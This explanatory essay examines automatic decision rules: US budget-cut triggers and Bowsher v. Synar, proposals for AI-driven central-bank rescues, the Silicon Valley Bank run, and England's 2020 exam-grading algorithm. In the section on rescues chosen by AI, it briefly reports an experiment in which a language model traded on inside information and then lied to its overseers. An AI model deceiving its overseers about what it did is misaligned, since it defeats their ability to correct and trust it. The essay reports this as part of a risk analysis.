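Congress had already tried automatic spending cuts. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero by 1991. If the expected deficit was too far above the limit, the act required automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes, with some exemptions. Tax revenue falls in a recession, which widens the deficit, so a rule of this kind tends to cut spending just when automatic stabilisers are raising it, unless lawmakers suspend the rule.

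The directors of the president's and Congress's budget offices each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts needed. They reported to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing agency, who reviewed their figures and sent his conclusions to the president. The president had to order exactly the cuts the Comptroller General specified. Congress then had a short period to make its own reductions before the order took effect.

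Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. In July 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The majority objected that Congress could dismiss the Comptroller General, which gave it control over an official who was carrying out the law. Under the Constitution, Congress makes laws but may not execute them. The justices did not object to setting a limit in advance or to making cuts follow from it.

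Defenders of the Act had argued that the Comptroller General's duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical". The majority disagreed, because he had to judge facts about the economy and interpret what the Act required. The conflicting calculations of June 2024 support the majority's view. Even a fixed rule needs someone to decide which figures count, so it matters who can dismiss that person. A president who could dismiss the officials running a payment trigger might also put pressure on them, particularly before an election.

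Synar's side had also argued that Congress had handed over too much of its own power. A lower court rejected this argument, finding that the Act gave officials enough guidance, and the Supreme Court did not decide the point. *Bowsher v. Synar* therefore neither endorsed nor condemned automatic budgeting in general.

The ruling also limits how Congress could stop automatic payments. The majority relied on *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 ruling that one chamber acting alone cannot reverse a decision that a law has entrusted to an official. Congress therefore could not give the House or the Senate the power to stop recession payments on its own. It could let the Treasury suspend them under stated conditions, but then the executive would judge whether to stop them.

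The justices left in place a fallback that Congress had written into the Act in case it lost in court. A joint committee would turn the budget offices' report into a resolution within five days. Both chambers would then vote on it without amendments, and the cuts would take effect only if it passed and the president signed it. This is close to Sahm's compromise, and the deadline and the ban on amendments would remove some of the delay that worries her. If a similar procedure had covered recession payments in August 2024, members of Congress would have had to decide whether to believe the signal, which Sahm herself had already publicly doubted. They might have decided wrongly, but voters could have held them to account at the election three months later.

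## The proposal for automatic central-bank rescues

When a bank runs short of cash, a central bank can lend to it without waiting for a legislature. Even a sound bank can need such a loan, because it has lent out or invested most of its depositors' money and cannot repay everyone at once. If enough depositors fear that the bank will fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and this run can make the bank fail. A central bank that makes such loans is acting as the lender of last resort.

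In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that officials will soon be too slow to respond to financial crises. They expect AI to speed up crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, so they want some central-bank lending to start without human approval. Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics. Uthemann is a researcher at the Bank of Canada but does not speak for it.

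### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs had already become much faster without autonomous AI. Silicon Valley Bank, which had many customers in the technology industry, had invested heavily in government bonds and had not protected itself against a rise in interest rates, which lowers the value of bonds. After this became public, frightened customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Together, these sums equalled about two-thirds of the bank's total assets at the end of 2021. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

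*Lender of Last Resort* (2025) calls the run on Silicon Valley Bank the largest single-day bank run in American history. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023) reported that the run took hours, while the runs of 2008 took days, and that the Federal Reserve attributed the speed to social media.

Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but could not get a big enough loan in time. Central banks lend against collateral, which is property the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* explains that such loans can be quick if a bank has signed up and pledged its collateral in advance. Silicon Valley Bank was unprepared. Some of the arrangements involved another lender, the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco. GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks*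 (2024) reports that, according to officials, Silicon Valley Bank failed before it could coordinate the pledges between the two lenders.

It is less clear that the bank deserved a loan. *Lender of Last Resort* argues that the bank was still solvent, meaning its assets were worth more than its debts, and partly blames regulators' decisions for the lack of a loan. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also criticised its own supervisors. But its review stops at 8 March, the day before the run, so it does not assess how officials handled the bank's last hours. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve said it had hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

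The episode supports Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about speed more strongly than their remedy. The bank lacked enough collateral in the right place, and an automatic loan would have needed that collateral too. If the bank had pledged it beforehand, an official could probably have approved a large loan that day.

Closing the bank on a Friday also gave officials a weekend to think. By Sunday the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, had recommended protecting all of the bank's depositors. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved this after consulting the president, according to the announcement republished by SFNet, a trade body for lenders. The Federal Reserve also set up a new lending programme that day. Borrowing from its existing discount window rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according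 to the Richmond Fed. Officials put together this broad rescue in about two days while markets were closed, and they would not have had that time in a run that took minutes on a Tuesday morning.

### How AI could make a run faster

Danielsson describes banks as seeking profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. When a shock hits, a bank has to decide which kind of day it is. If its survival isn't at stake, the bank does best by staying in the market, where it can buy assets cheaply from those who panic, but if it is, the bank should sell and call in its loans before others do. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the investment firm Archegos, which collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank got out early with small losses, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion because they reacted last.

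AI can make this decision faster than a person can. Banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to absorb small shocks by staying in the market, but to amplify large ones by all pulling out at once. Markets would be calmer on most days, and central banks might wrongly conclude that AI had made the financial system safer.

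The systems are likely to join a run at the same time because many banks will use models from the same few companies, trained on similar data. One system's sales also move prices, which may lead other systems to sell. Danielsson points out that even a convincing fake video of a bank's collapse could start a run before anyone had checked it.

Requiring human approval could make matters worse even if officials would approve the right loan, because a bank's AI system has to consider whether help will arrive in time. If officials need a day to agree on a loan and the system estimates that the bank will run out of cash in an hour, the loan gives it no reason to stay in the market. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore say that keeping a human in the loop "may even be counterproductive".

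This forecast is plausible, but no AI-driven crisis has yet tested it. Share prices can collapse within minutes, as they did in the 2010 flash crash, but bank deposits may move more slowly because payment systems have opening hours and banks can limit transfers.

### A model of who gets out in time

Danielsson and Uthemann set out part of the argument mathematically in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025). In their model, each investor chooses whether to stay or run, and the financial system fails if too many run. The symbols are:

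- θ (theta), the strength of the system, measured as the share of investors who can run before it fails
- θ*, the level of strength below which the system does fail
- b, the benefit an investor gets from staying if the system survives
- c, the cost of staying, which the investor bears either way
- μ (mu), the share of investors that use AI, all of which act in time
- p, the share of the other investors who manage to act in time

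An investor should stay only if the system's chance of survival is at least c/b. If staying costs 1 and pays 2, for example, that chance must be at least 50 percent.

Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the system's strength and runs if that estimate is too low. When c/b is 0.5, an undecided investor thinks survival and failure are equally likely, so their estimate is θ*. If the system's true strength is θ*, half of the estimates will be below it, and half of the investors will want to run. More generally, the share who want to run when the true strength is θ* is c/b.

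Only those who act in time can bring the system down. That is all of the AI investors, μ, and a share p of the rest, (1 − μ)p. Multiplying this total by the share who want to run gives the level of strength at which the system just fails:

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

The table shows the results when c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6.

| Share of AI investors (μ) | Share of all investors who can act in time | System fails if its strength is below (θ*) |
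|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A system with a strength of 0.35 would therefore survive with no AI investors but fail if half of the investors used AI. It would fail because more of the investors who want to leave would do so before the system could recover, not because anyone had become more pessimistic.

The model assumes the most important point, that AI investors always act in time and others often do not. If p were 1, the formula would reduce to c/b and AI would make no difference. The formula also has no measure of time, so it cannot show that a crisis would take minutes. More AI investors can only raise θ* or leave it unchanged, so the formula omits the calming effect that Danielsson and Uthemann expect in small shocks. It also does not give the probability of a crisis, which depends on how often the system's strength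 falls below θ*.

The formula shows how a promise of lending could help. If half of the investors used AI and the promise made staying less costly, cutting c/b from 0.5 to 0.3, θ* would fall from 0.40 to 0.24. That is lower than the 0.30 it was without any AI. Slowing the AI investors would also help. If only 60 percent of them could act in time, like everyone else, θ* would return to 0.30 even without the promise.

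Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that authorities could switch the AI off in a crisis, because banks will depend on it and the shutdown might do more damage than the run. This is a good objection to a kill switch but a weaker one to a delay, because a payment system can hold a large transfer for an hour whether a person or a machine ordered it. The danger of a delay is that people who expect to be locked in will take their money out sooner, as critics said of China's trading halts.

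### Lending set off by a trigger or chosen by AI

Danielsson and Uthemann's simplest remedy is a lending facility with fixed triggers, which needs no AI. When chosen market indicators reached a set level, banks could automatically borrow cash or securities from the central bank. Large non-bank financial firms might need access too. The central bank would set collateral requirements beforehand and apply a "haircut", lending less than the collateral is worth.

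A central bank could cap the automatic loan and leave anything larger to officials. The faster the run, the less time this would give them. The table assumes that customers withdraw $42 billion at a steady rate and that the bank has only a $20 billion automatic loan to pay them with. *Lender of Last Resort* gives the $42 billion figure for Silicon Valley Bank's run.

| Time in which customers withdraw $42 billion (illustrative) | How long $20 billion would last |
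|---|---|
| 10 hours | Nearly 5 hours |
| 1 hour | 29 minutes |
| 10 minutes | About 5 minutes |

Officials can meet and examine the bank's accounts in five hours, but in five minutes they could do little more than approve or refuse a machine's recommendation. A cap also lets depositors work out roughly when the money will run out, which may encourage them to withdraw their deposits before then.

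Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably also need an AI system that chooses how to intervene. Several authorities would train it together, each keeping its own data confidential and sharing only what the model had learned from it. The system would watch for weaknesses and, in a crisis, simulate several responses and carry out the best. It could do this by itself or with a human on the loop.

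To run these simulations, the central bank's system would have direct links to the AI systems of private firms. It could query them on how they would respond to a 10 percent fall in bond prices, for instance, without seeing the firms' data. In quiet times, officials could use the responses to find how large a shock would make many firms sell at once. This might reveal dangers that no single firm can see.

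The answers would be useful only if the private systems behaved the same way in a real crisis. A firm that knew its answers would influence a rescue would have an incentive to adjust them. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to obey securities law and maximise profits. It traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

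### Little experience of rare events

The strongest objection to letting AI choose the rescue comes from Danielsson and Uthemann's own work. They warn of "wrong-way risk", in which people come to trust AI on routine tasks, for which it has plenty of data, but it is least reliable in the rare events that matter most. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last, partly because regulators have guarded against a repeat. Before 2008, nobody had collected much of the data that would have revealed the danger.

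In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) rated how well regulators' tasks suit AI. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Responsibility | Consequences of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud and checking compliance | Ample | Clear | Mostly clear | Small |
| Dealing with a small bank's failure | Limited | Clear | Mostly clear | Moderate |
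| Dealing with a large bank's failure or severe market turmoil | Rare | Complex | Often unclear | Severe |
| Dealing with a global crisis | Very rare or unavailable | Complex and conflicting | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

An AI that chose rescues would work on the last two rows of the table. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that officials will be too slow, and that limiting AI to advice won't last because officials will come to depend on the AI. These are reasons to expect authorities to hand over the decision, but they don't show that the AI would decide well.

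The 2023 paper also explains well what people contribute in a severe crisis. Ministers, central bankers, judges and private firms pool what they know, including things nobody has written down, and sometimes invent a new solution. Sweden's central bank did so in 1992 by dividing troubled banks into good and bad parts. An AI trained on earlier rescues might have found no similar case to copy.

Central banks may also end up using the same AI models as the banks they oversee, since few companies can build the best ones. Danielsson warned in 2026 that officials would then miss the same problems as the banks and might treat agreement between the systems as evidence that nothing was wrong. Duty officers faced a similar danger in June 1980, when faulty equipment in one place made false missile warnings appear on two commands' screens. Using models from several suppliers would help, but if the models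 disagreed, someone would need time to choose between them.

Fixed triggers avoid some of these problems, but they would still misjudge a crisis that did not show up in the chosen indicators.

### Moral hazard and the gaming of triggers

A promise of rescue can make a rescue more likely to be needed, because people take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Central banks therefore often prefer "constructive ambiguity", deliberately leaving it unclear whether and when they will help.

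Danielsson argues that a well-designed trigger could keep moral hazard low. If traders' AI systems can reliably predict that the central bank will act when prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to pursue strategies that pay only if prices fall further. But he accepts that a badly designed trigger would invite gaming.

Suppose a central bank promises cheap loans once bond prices have fallen 10 percent, and they have fallen 9 percent. A fund could sell enough bonds to push prices down the last point, losing $20 million on the sales. If the cheap loan then saved it $50 million, it would make $30 million by setting off the rescue. The central bank could discourage this by charging more for its loans or by requiring prices to stay low for several hours. But a higher charge would make the promise less reassuring, and a longer wait would lose the speed that automation is meant to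 provide.

Lending by mistake usually costs less than automatic spending by mistake, because borrowers have to repay. If the flash crash of 2010 had triggered automatic loans, for example, borrowers might have repaid them within days. The larger danger is lending to a firm that then fails. A central bank that lends $90 against bonds worth $100 has some protection, but if the firm fails and the bonds drop to $80, the public loses $10.

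In *The global financial system in 2026*, Danielsson (2026) also warns against rescuing too often. He compares regulators who fight every crisis to foresters who put out every small fire, which lets undergrowth build up until a fire is too big to stop. He cites Silicon Valley Bank as a sign that governments now fight every crisis, and recommends saving resources for shocks that threaten the whole system. An automatic facility would have to recognise those shocks from a few indicators in the first minutes, when even experienced officials might be unsure.

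### Rules and discretion

Economists have long argued about whether central banks should follow fixed rules or use their judgement. In 1960 Milton Friedman proposed that the amount of money in the American economy grow at a steady rate of about 3 to 5 percent a year, regardless of economic conditions. He thought central bankers knew too little to do better, and that their decisions often made things worse because they took effect after long and variable delays. He also objected to giving a few unelected officials so much power.

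Friedman's rule needed no trigger and left no room for judging whether a crisis had begun. An automatic rescue depends on that judgement, even if officials make it years earlier by choosing an indicator. Several central banks adopted money targets in the 1970s but later dropped them as the link between money and spending became unreliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart had warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The same could happen to a market indicator once traders know that it triggers the release of public money.

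Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different case for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can get worse results than one bound by a rule, because people anticipate what it will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people expect the government to protect houses there, they will build them, and the government will then find it worthwhile to pay for dams and levees.

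Banks may take more risks if they expect a rescue, just as people may build on a flood plain if they expect the government to protect them. A government may say that it won't rescue reckless banks, but once one is about to bring down others, a rescue will look like the better choice. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore suggests a binding commitment to refuse some rescues, while Danielsson and Uthemann want a binding commitment to provide some. One rule could do both by guaranteeing loans to banks that had pledged good collateral in advance and refusing the rest, although a government might still give way if a refusal threatened the whole system.

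An AI that chose the best intervention in each crisis would be using discretion, as officials do now, rather than following a rule in this sense. Banks could expect it to rescue them whenever that looked best at the time. It would act faster than officials but would not solve Kydland and Prescott's problem.

### Who answers for the loan

In March 2023 the public knew who had approved the rescue, and Congress could question her about it. A fixed trigger would weaken this accountability, though voters could still blame the legislators or central bankers who had chosen it. If an AI chose the loan, its designers, the officials who installed it and the company that supplied the model could each blame the others.

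Danielsson and Uthemann point out in a 2023 paper that an authority can retrain or dismiss an official who makes a mistake, and a court can ask the official to explain the decision. An AI may be unable to give an explanation that a judge can follow. An official's error may affect only one case, while an authority that uses one AI for every decision could repeat the same error everywhere. They add that political leaders take charge in the worst crises because nobody else has the legitimacy to change the law or redistribute large sums.

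A legislature could supply some of that legitimacy in advance by voting on the triggers, the collateral and a maximum amount. Advance approval would be harder for an AI that could choose its own interventions, because lawmakers would not know what they were approving. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending programmes since 2010. An automatic facility for firms other than banks would probably need either a new law or a standing approval that bound later secretaries.

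### What central banks and regulators have done

Officials have mostly responded to AI by monitoring it and preparing for trouble. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Arab News' *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk* describes the Bank's approach as unusually proactive. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

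The Bank of England has also moved towards faster lending. In January 2025 it opened a facility through which pension funds and insurers can sign up to borrow against British government bonds if the market for those bonds breaks down. The firms prepare in advance, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend, but the Bank decides when to switch the facility on.

The International Monetary Fund shares much of their diagnosis. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post on the Fund's blog, Adrian (2026) writes that future flash crashes may come from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He recommends closer monitoring of AI trading, stress tests that account for its speed, and plans for the failure of a shared supplier. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England have already extended their resilience rules to cover outside suppliers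 of AI and cloud computing. Adrian also says that AI should support supervisors' judgement, not replace it. He is writing about tools for overseeing banks, but the principle would also count against an AI that chose rescues by itself.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), go further in questioning responses that come after the fact. Their paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, studies AI agents, which take actions instead of only making predictions. Suppose ten banks' agents each misread the market on 1 day in 100. If their errors are independent, all ten will almost never be wrong on the same day. If they share a model with the same flaw, all ten may be wrong together on 1 day in 100, and adding more banks that use the model would not reduce that risk.

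Nagaraj and Lee conclude that neither monitoring nor later detection can remove this shared risk, so authorities should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. For irreversible harm, the result depends on their assumption that a review cannot stop the action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, and the paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's views. Many financial losses are partly reversible, so emergency lending still has a role.

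Their argument still exposes a weakness in the plan for several authorities to train one AI together. If that AI misread a crisis, every central bank relying on it could choose the wrong rescue at the same time.

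## England's 2020 exam grades and public trust in machine decisions

A single AI that chose rescues for several central banks could make the same mistake in all of them. In 2020, after the pandemic closed schools, England used a much simpler system to set hundreds of thousands of exam grades at once. It was a statistical model that followed fixed rules, not AI. Officials presented the results as fair, but students protested, and the government withdrew the grades four days after releasing them.

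A levels are the main exams for university entry in England, and students usually take them at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, and a U is a fail. On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised him that holding them with social distancing was the best option. He instead asked Ofqual for grades based on teachers' assessments and told it to prevent excessive grade inflation, as Ofqual (2020) later explained to a parliamentary committee.

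Officials used a formula to make grades mean the same thing in thousands of schools, not to save time, as they had almost five months. Teachers' grades alone would not have achieved this consistency. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others.

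### How the model set a grade

Teachers gave each student a grade in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. For most classes the model used only the ranking. It worked out how many of each grade the school should get, and exam boards assigned them in order of the ranking.

The calculation started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It then allowed for whether this year's students were stronger than earlier ones, judging by their GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. For each grade, the formula was:

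P = c + r(q − p)

Here P is the share of this year's class that should get the grade or better, and c is the share of the school's earlier students who did. The terms q and p are predictions of that share for this year's class and the earlier students, based on how students with similar GCSE results had done nationally. The share of students whose GCSE results were on record is r.

Suppose that 19.1 percent of a school's earlier students got an A or better, and that GCSE results predict 24 percent for this year's class and 20 percent for the earlier students. If r is 0.9, then 22.7 percent of this year's class should get an A or better. A student's own GCSE results affected her grade only by counting towards the prediction for her class.

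Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that had 89 students in a subject over three years. The table applies that school's record to an imaginary class of 30 with similar GCSE results.

| Grade | Earlier students, out of 89 | Expected number in a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 2.0 |
| A | 11 | 3.7 |
| B | 21 | 7.1 |
| C | 28 | 9.4 |
| D | 13 | 4.4 |
| E | 6 | 2.0 |
| U | 4 | 1.3 |

Small classes were an exception, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. Students in classes of fewer than five received the grades their teachers gave them. For classes of five to 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with the statistics. Teachers' grades were generous, so students in small classes benefited. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had very small classes, and the share of students getting an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above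 the statistical prediction. Only 9 percent of schools had very small classes in mathematics, where the difference was 0.4 percentage points.

Private schools benefited in particular. Ofqual knew this beforehand but found no solution. It could have kept national results level by marking larger classes more harshly, but judged this unfair to their students.

### Accurate on average, wrong for individuals

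About one student fails in the imaginary class of 30, which is right for the school on average over many years. But if each student has a 4.5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, about a quarter of years will have no failures. In those years, the model would normally still give a U to the bottom-ranked student, who would have passed the exam.

Top students could suffer too. If a school had no A* grades in three years, its best student could get one only if her whole class had better GCSE results than earlier classes. Ofqual worried about bright students at schools with poor records and estimated that the problem affected about 0.2 percent of grades. If that share held for A levels, about 1,400 of the 718,276 grades would have been affected.

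Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the results of 2019, when students had sat real exams. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, it placed more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also assumed in the tests that schools would rank their students correctly. In 2020 teachers had to produce the rankings, often while working from home, and any mistakes in them affected the results.

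Ordinary exam grades are also inexact. Ofqual found that its model predicted the right grade about as often as examiners give the grade a senior examiner would have given. But a student marked by a harsh examiner has at least had a chance to show what she can do.

Ofqual's choice of statistic also made the results look less severe than they were. It reported that 96.4 percent of A-level grades matched the teacher's grade or came within one grade of it. In the same data, the model lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 percent. Because most students take several subjects, the share of students affected was higher. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that 68 percent of students received at least one grade below their teachers' assessment. About one in ten lost three or more grades in total, for example by getting ACD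 instead of ABB.

Many people believed the model was biased against poorer students. Noden and colleagues found no evidence of this once they allowed for students' schools and subjects, and only very small differences by sex and ethnicity. Their study was a joint project of Ofqual, the Department for Education and the schools inspectorate, so the agencies were partly judging their own work. The finding is still plausible, but it was little comfort to students who had lost three grades.

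### Warnings and promises before results day

Officials had known about the main faults for weeks. *Exam results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), a note written by a senior government official a week after the reversal, sets out the warnings. Ofqual had considered the problem of strong students at weak schools when it responded to its consultation, and had concluded that any correction would create unfairness elsewhere. On 24 June Jon Coles, the head of a group of schools and a former senior official in the department, objected that the model ignored most of the grades teachers had given. Williamson met him in July and then told Ofqual he was concerned about how many grades the model would lower. Ofqual answered that it could not make the model more flexible.

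On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, an exams organisation, warned the department that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students. He suggested giving their names to universities, which could then treat them more sensitively. Officials decided to leave the problem to appeals.

Ofqual sounded much more confident in public. Its chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in a Sunday newspaper on 9 August that the regulator had tested 12 models and chosen "the most accurate and the most fair" (Taylor, 2020, *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year*). He admitted in the same article that some results would need review and that no model could determine how a student would have performed on the day. He also explained that students could not appeal against their teachers' judgement, though a school could appeal if its 2020 class was very different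 from earlier ones.

By the time students received their results on 13 August, Scotland had withdrawn grades from a similar model. Prime Minister Boris Johnson nevertheless defended England's system as "robust" and called the results "dependable for employers", according to HuffPost's *How The Government Changed Its Tuned On Controversial Exams Algorithm* (2020). When an interviewer asked Williamson that day for a cast-iron guarantee that he would not be forced into a U-turn, he replied, "Absolutely."

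### How students got the decision reversed

The guarantee lasted until Monday 17 August, when Ofqual announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. According to PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-Level and GCSE results ditched as Gavin Williamson U-turns*, Williamson said he had realised over the weekend that there were "unfairnesses". The next day, in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) apologised and said there was more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

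The students harmed knew it at once, which helped get the grades corrected. A student could compare her grade with what she and her teachers had expected, and journalists could report the most striking cases. Nobody outside an army can check a secret list of bombing targets this way.

Ofqual also made its method public, but not in full until 13 August. It had released a short film and a factsheet about the model earlier, and had told schools in *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that the precise details would have to wait until results days. The details let outsiders see how the model treated small classes and why private schools had gained.

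Students could also direct their protests at someone with the power to act. Williamson had chosen the policy and was answerable to Parliament, although it was less clear who was responsible for each later decision. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for using mock exams in appeals. Later that day it announced that its board was reviewing them (*Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020*, 2020). At a House of Commons (2020) education committee hearing, an MP pointed out that the department had implied the switch to teachers' grades was Ofqual's decision, and asked Taylor which body had authority over what.

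Finally, schools had already submitted their own grades in June, so exam boards could use them to replace the model's results without collecting anything new. If the model had been the only source of grades, the protests would have been just as loud, but ministers would have had little to offer instead.

Appeals were the official way to correct a grade, but they would have been too slow for many students. Universities were deciding on places from the day the results came out, so a student who won her appeal weeks later might have found her course full. Ofqual's planned autumn exams had the same drawback.

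### Whether the new grades were more accurate

Noden and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the teacher's grade or the model's was closer to what a particular student would have achieved. The government had therefore replaced grades that people would not accept with more acceptable ones that may have been less accurate overall.

The correction also raised grades but never lowered them. Students whose teachers had been too generous kept the higher grade, as did the few whose grades the model had raised, and neither group had any reason to protest. The people who would lose from inflated grades, such as the following year's applicants for the same jobs and courses, were harder to identify and had not yet been harmed. Public protest works well against errors whose victims know who they are, but it can leave other errors uncorrected or add to them.

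Taylor and MacNamara disagree about whether a better model would have prevented the protests. Taylor told the committee that a better model would not have made the results much more acceptable, because the real problem was giving students grades for exams they had not sat. MacNamara thought officials could have corrected many faults before results day, though she called her conclusions initial. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that the models in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all lost public confidence, which supports Taylor. But all four relied on similar kinds of data, so their failure is weak evidence about how the public would have received a model with more human checking.

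Some checking would have been feasible. In the two weeks after Oates's warning, fifty people could between them have reviewed 4,000 students, spending an hour on each. Ofqual doubted that anyone could tell in advance which grades to change, but reviewers could at least have looked for gross anomalies. The Cambridge exam board, for example, told the government about a student with an A in further mathematics and a D in mathematics.

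Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chief regulator resigned that week, and a day later the department announced that its top civil servant was leaving, according to the Inverness Courier's *From ‘mutant algorithms’ to resignations*. The algorithm had not malfunctioned, and Taylor said it had lost public confidence even where it was working exactly as Ofqual intended. Ministers had asked for results like the previous year's, and the model produced them at the expense of individual students. Norbert Wiener had warned about a similar mistake in 1960.

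### Trust before and after a mistake

Ofqual's consultation on the arrangements for that summer had 12,623 respondents (Ofqual, 2020), and Taylor later said that 89 percent of those who answered had agreed with the aims of adjusting grades statistically. The public therefore seemed to support the model, but nobody had asked respondents whether they would accept a formula that lowered nearly two grades in five, possibly including their own. Taylor concluded that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds when it affects them.

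Psychologists have found a similar change in experiments. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked Americans to choose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. In one task, the forecasts predicted how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

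In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in people who had not seen the algorithm fail. In one experiment, about 200 participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. They moved their guesses 45 percent of the way towards the second estimate if they believed it came from an algorithm, but only 30 percent of the way towards the same estimate if they believed it came from other people.

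These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because people may trust a machine a good deal at first and lose that trust quickly when they see it make a mistake. This fits what happened in England, although the students had far more at stake than the participants in either study, and many had never trusted the model.

### Opinion on weapons and government AI

Opinion on autonomous weapons depends heavily on what people are told. Ipsos polled adults in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such weapons banned. It described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and asked respondents how they felt about their use in war. About 61 percent opposed it and 21 percent supported it. Ipsos did not tell respondents how reliable the weapons would be or what would happen without them.

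Michael Horowitz included some of these conditions in two survey experiments with Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use them to protect American troops.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined reliability directly. Attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons made more or fewer errors than human-controlled ones. A government could therefore win support by promising a low error rate. Survey respondents have to take that promise as given, just as those in the experiments on automated nuclear threats had to believe the system was switched on.

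General polls give less guidance. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People in either group could still support using AI to detect missiles or oppose letting it choose targets. Political loyalty may also influence the answers. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention surveys in which the American left was more resistant to AI than the right. They think the Trump administration's use of AI has helped to polarise opinion.

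People's opinions of machines can also differ from how they behave when they use one. Many Americans dislike the idea of autonomous weapons, for instance, but the US Army's Patriot crews deferred to their machine.

People can also use a system without consenting to it. A student who used her calculated grade to claim a university place on 14 August had accepted the grade in practice, but the alternative was to wait for an autumn exam and perhaps lose the place. To consent, people need to know roughly how often the system will be wrong and what will happen to those it is wrong about, and they need a realistic way to refuse.

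### What a promise of safety has to show

A promise that a system is safe means little without a failure rate. Taylor said Ofqual had chosen the most accurate model, but this meant only the most accurate of the 12 it had tested, which could still be wrong too often. Even if a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

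The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. Ofqual's tests assumed that the rankings of students were correct, and the Patriot missile system's automatic procedure was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. A failure rate measured in one setting can be badly wrong for another, and crises are by definition unusual.

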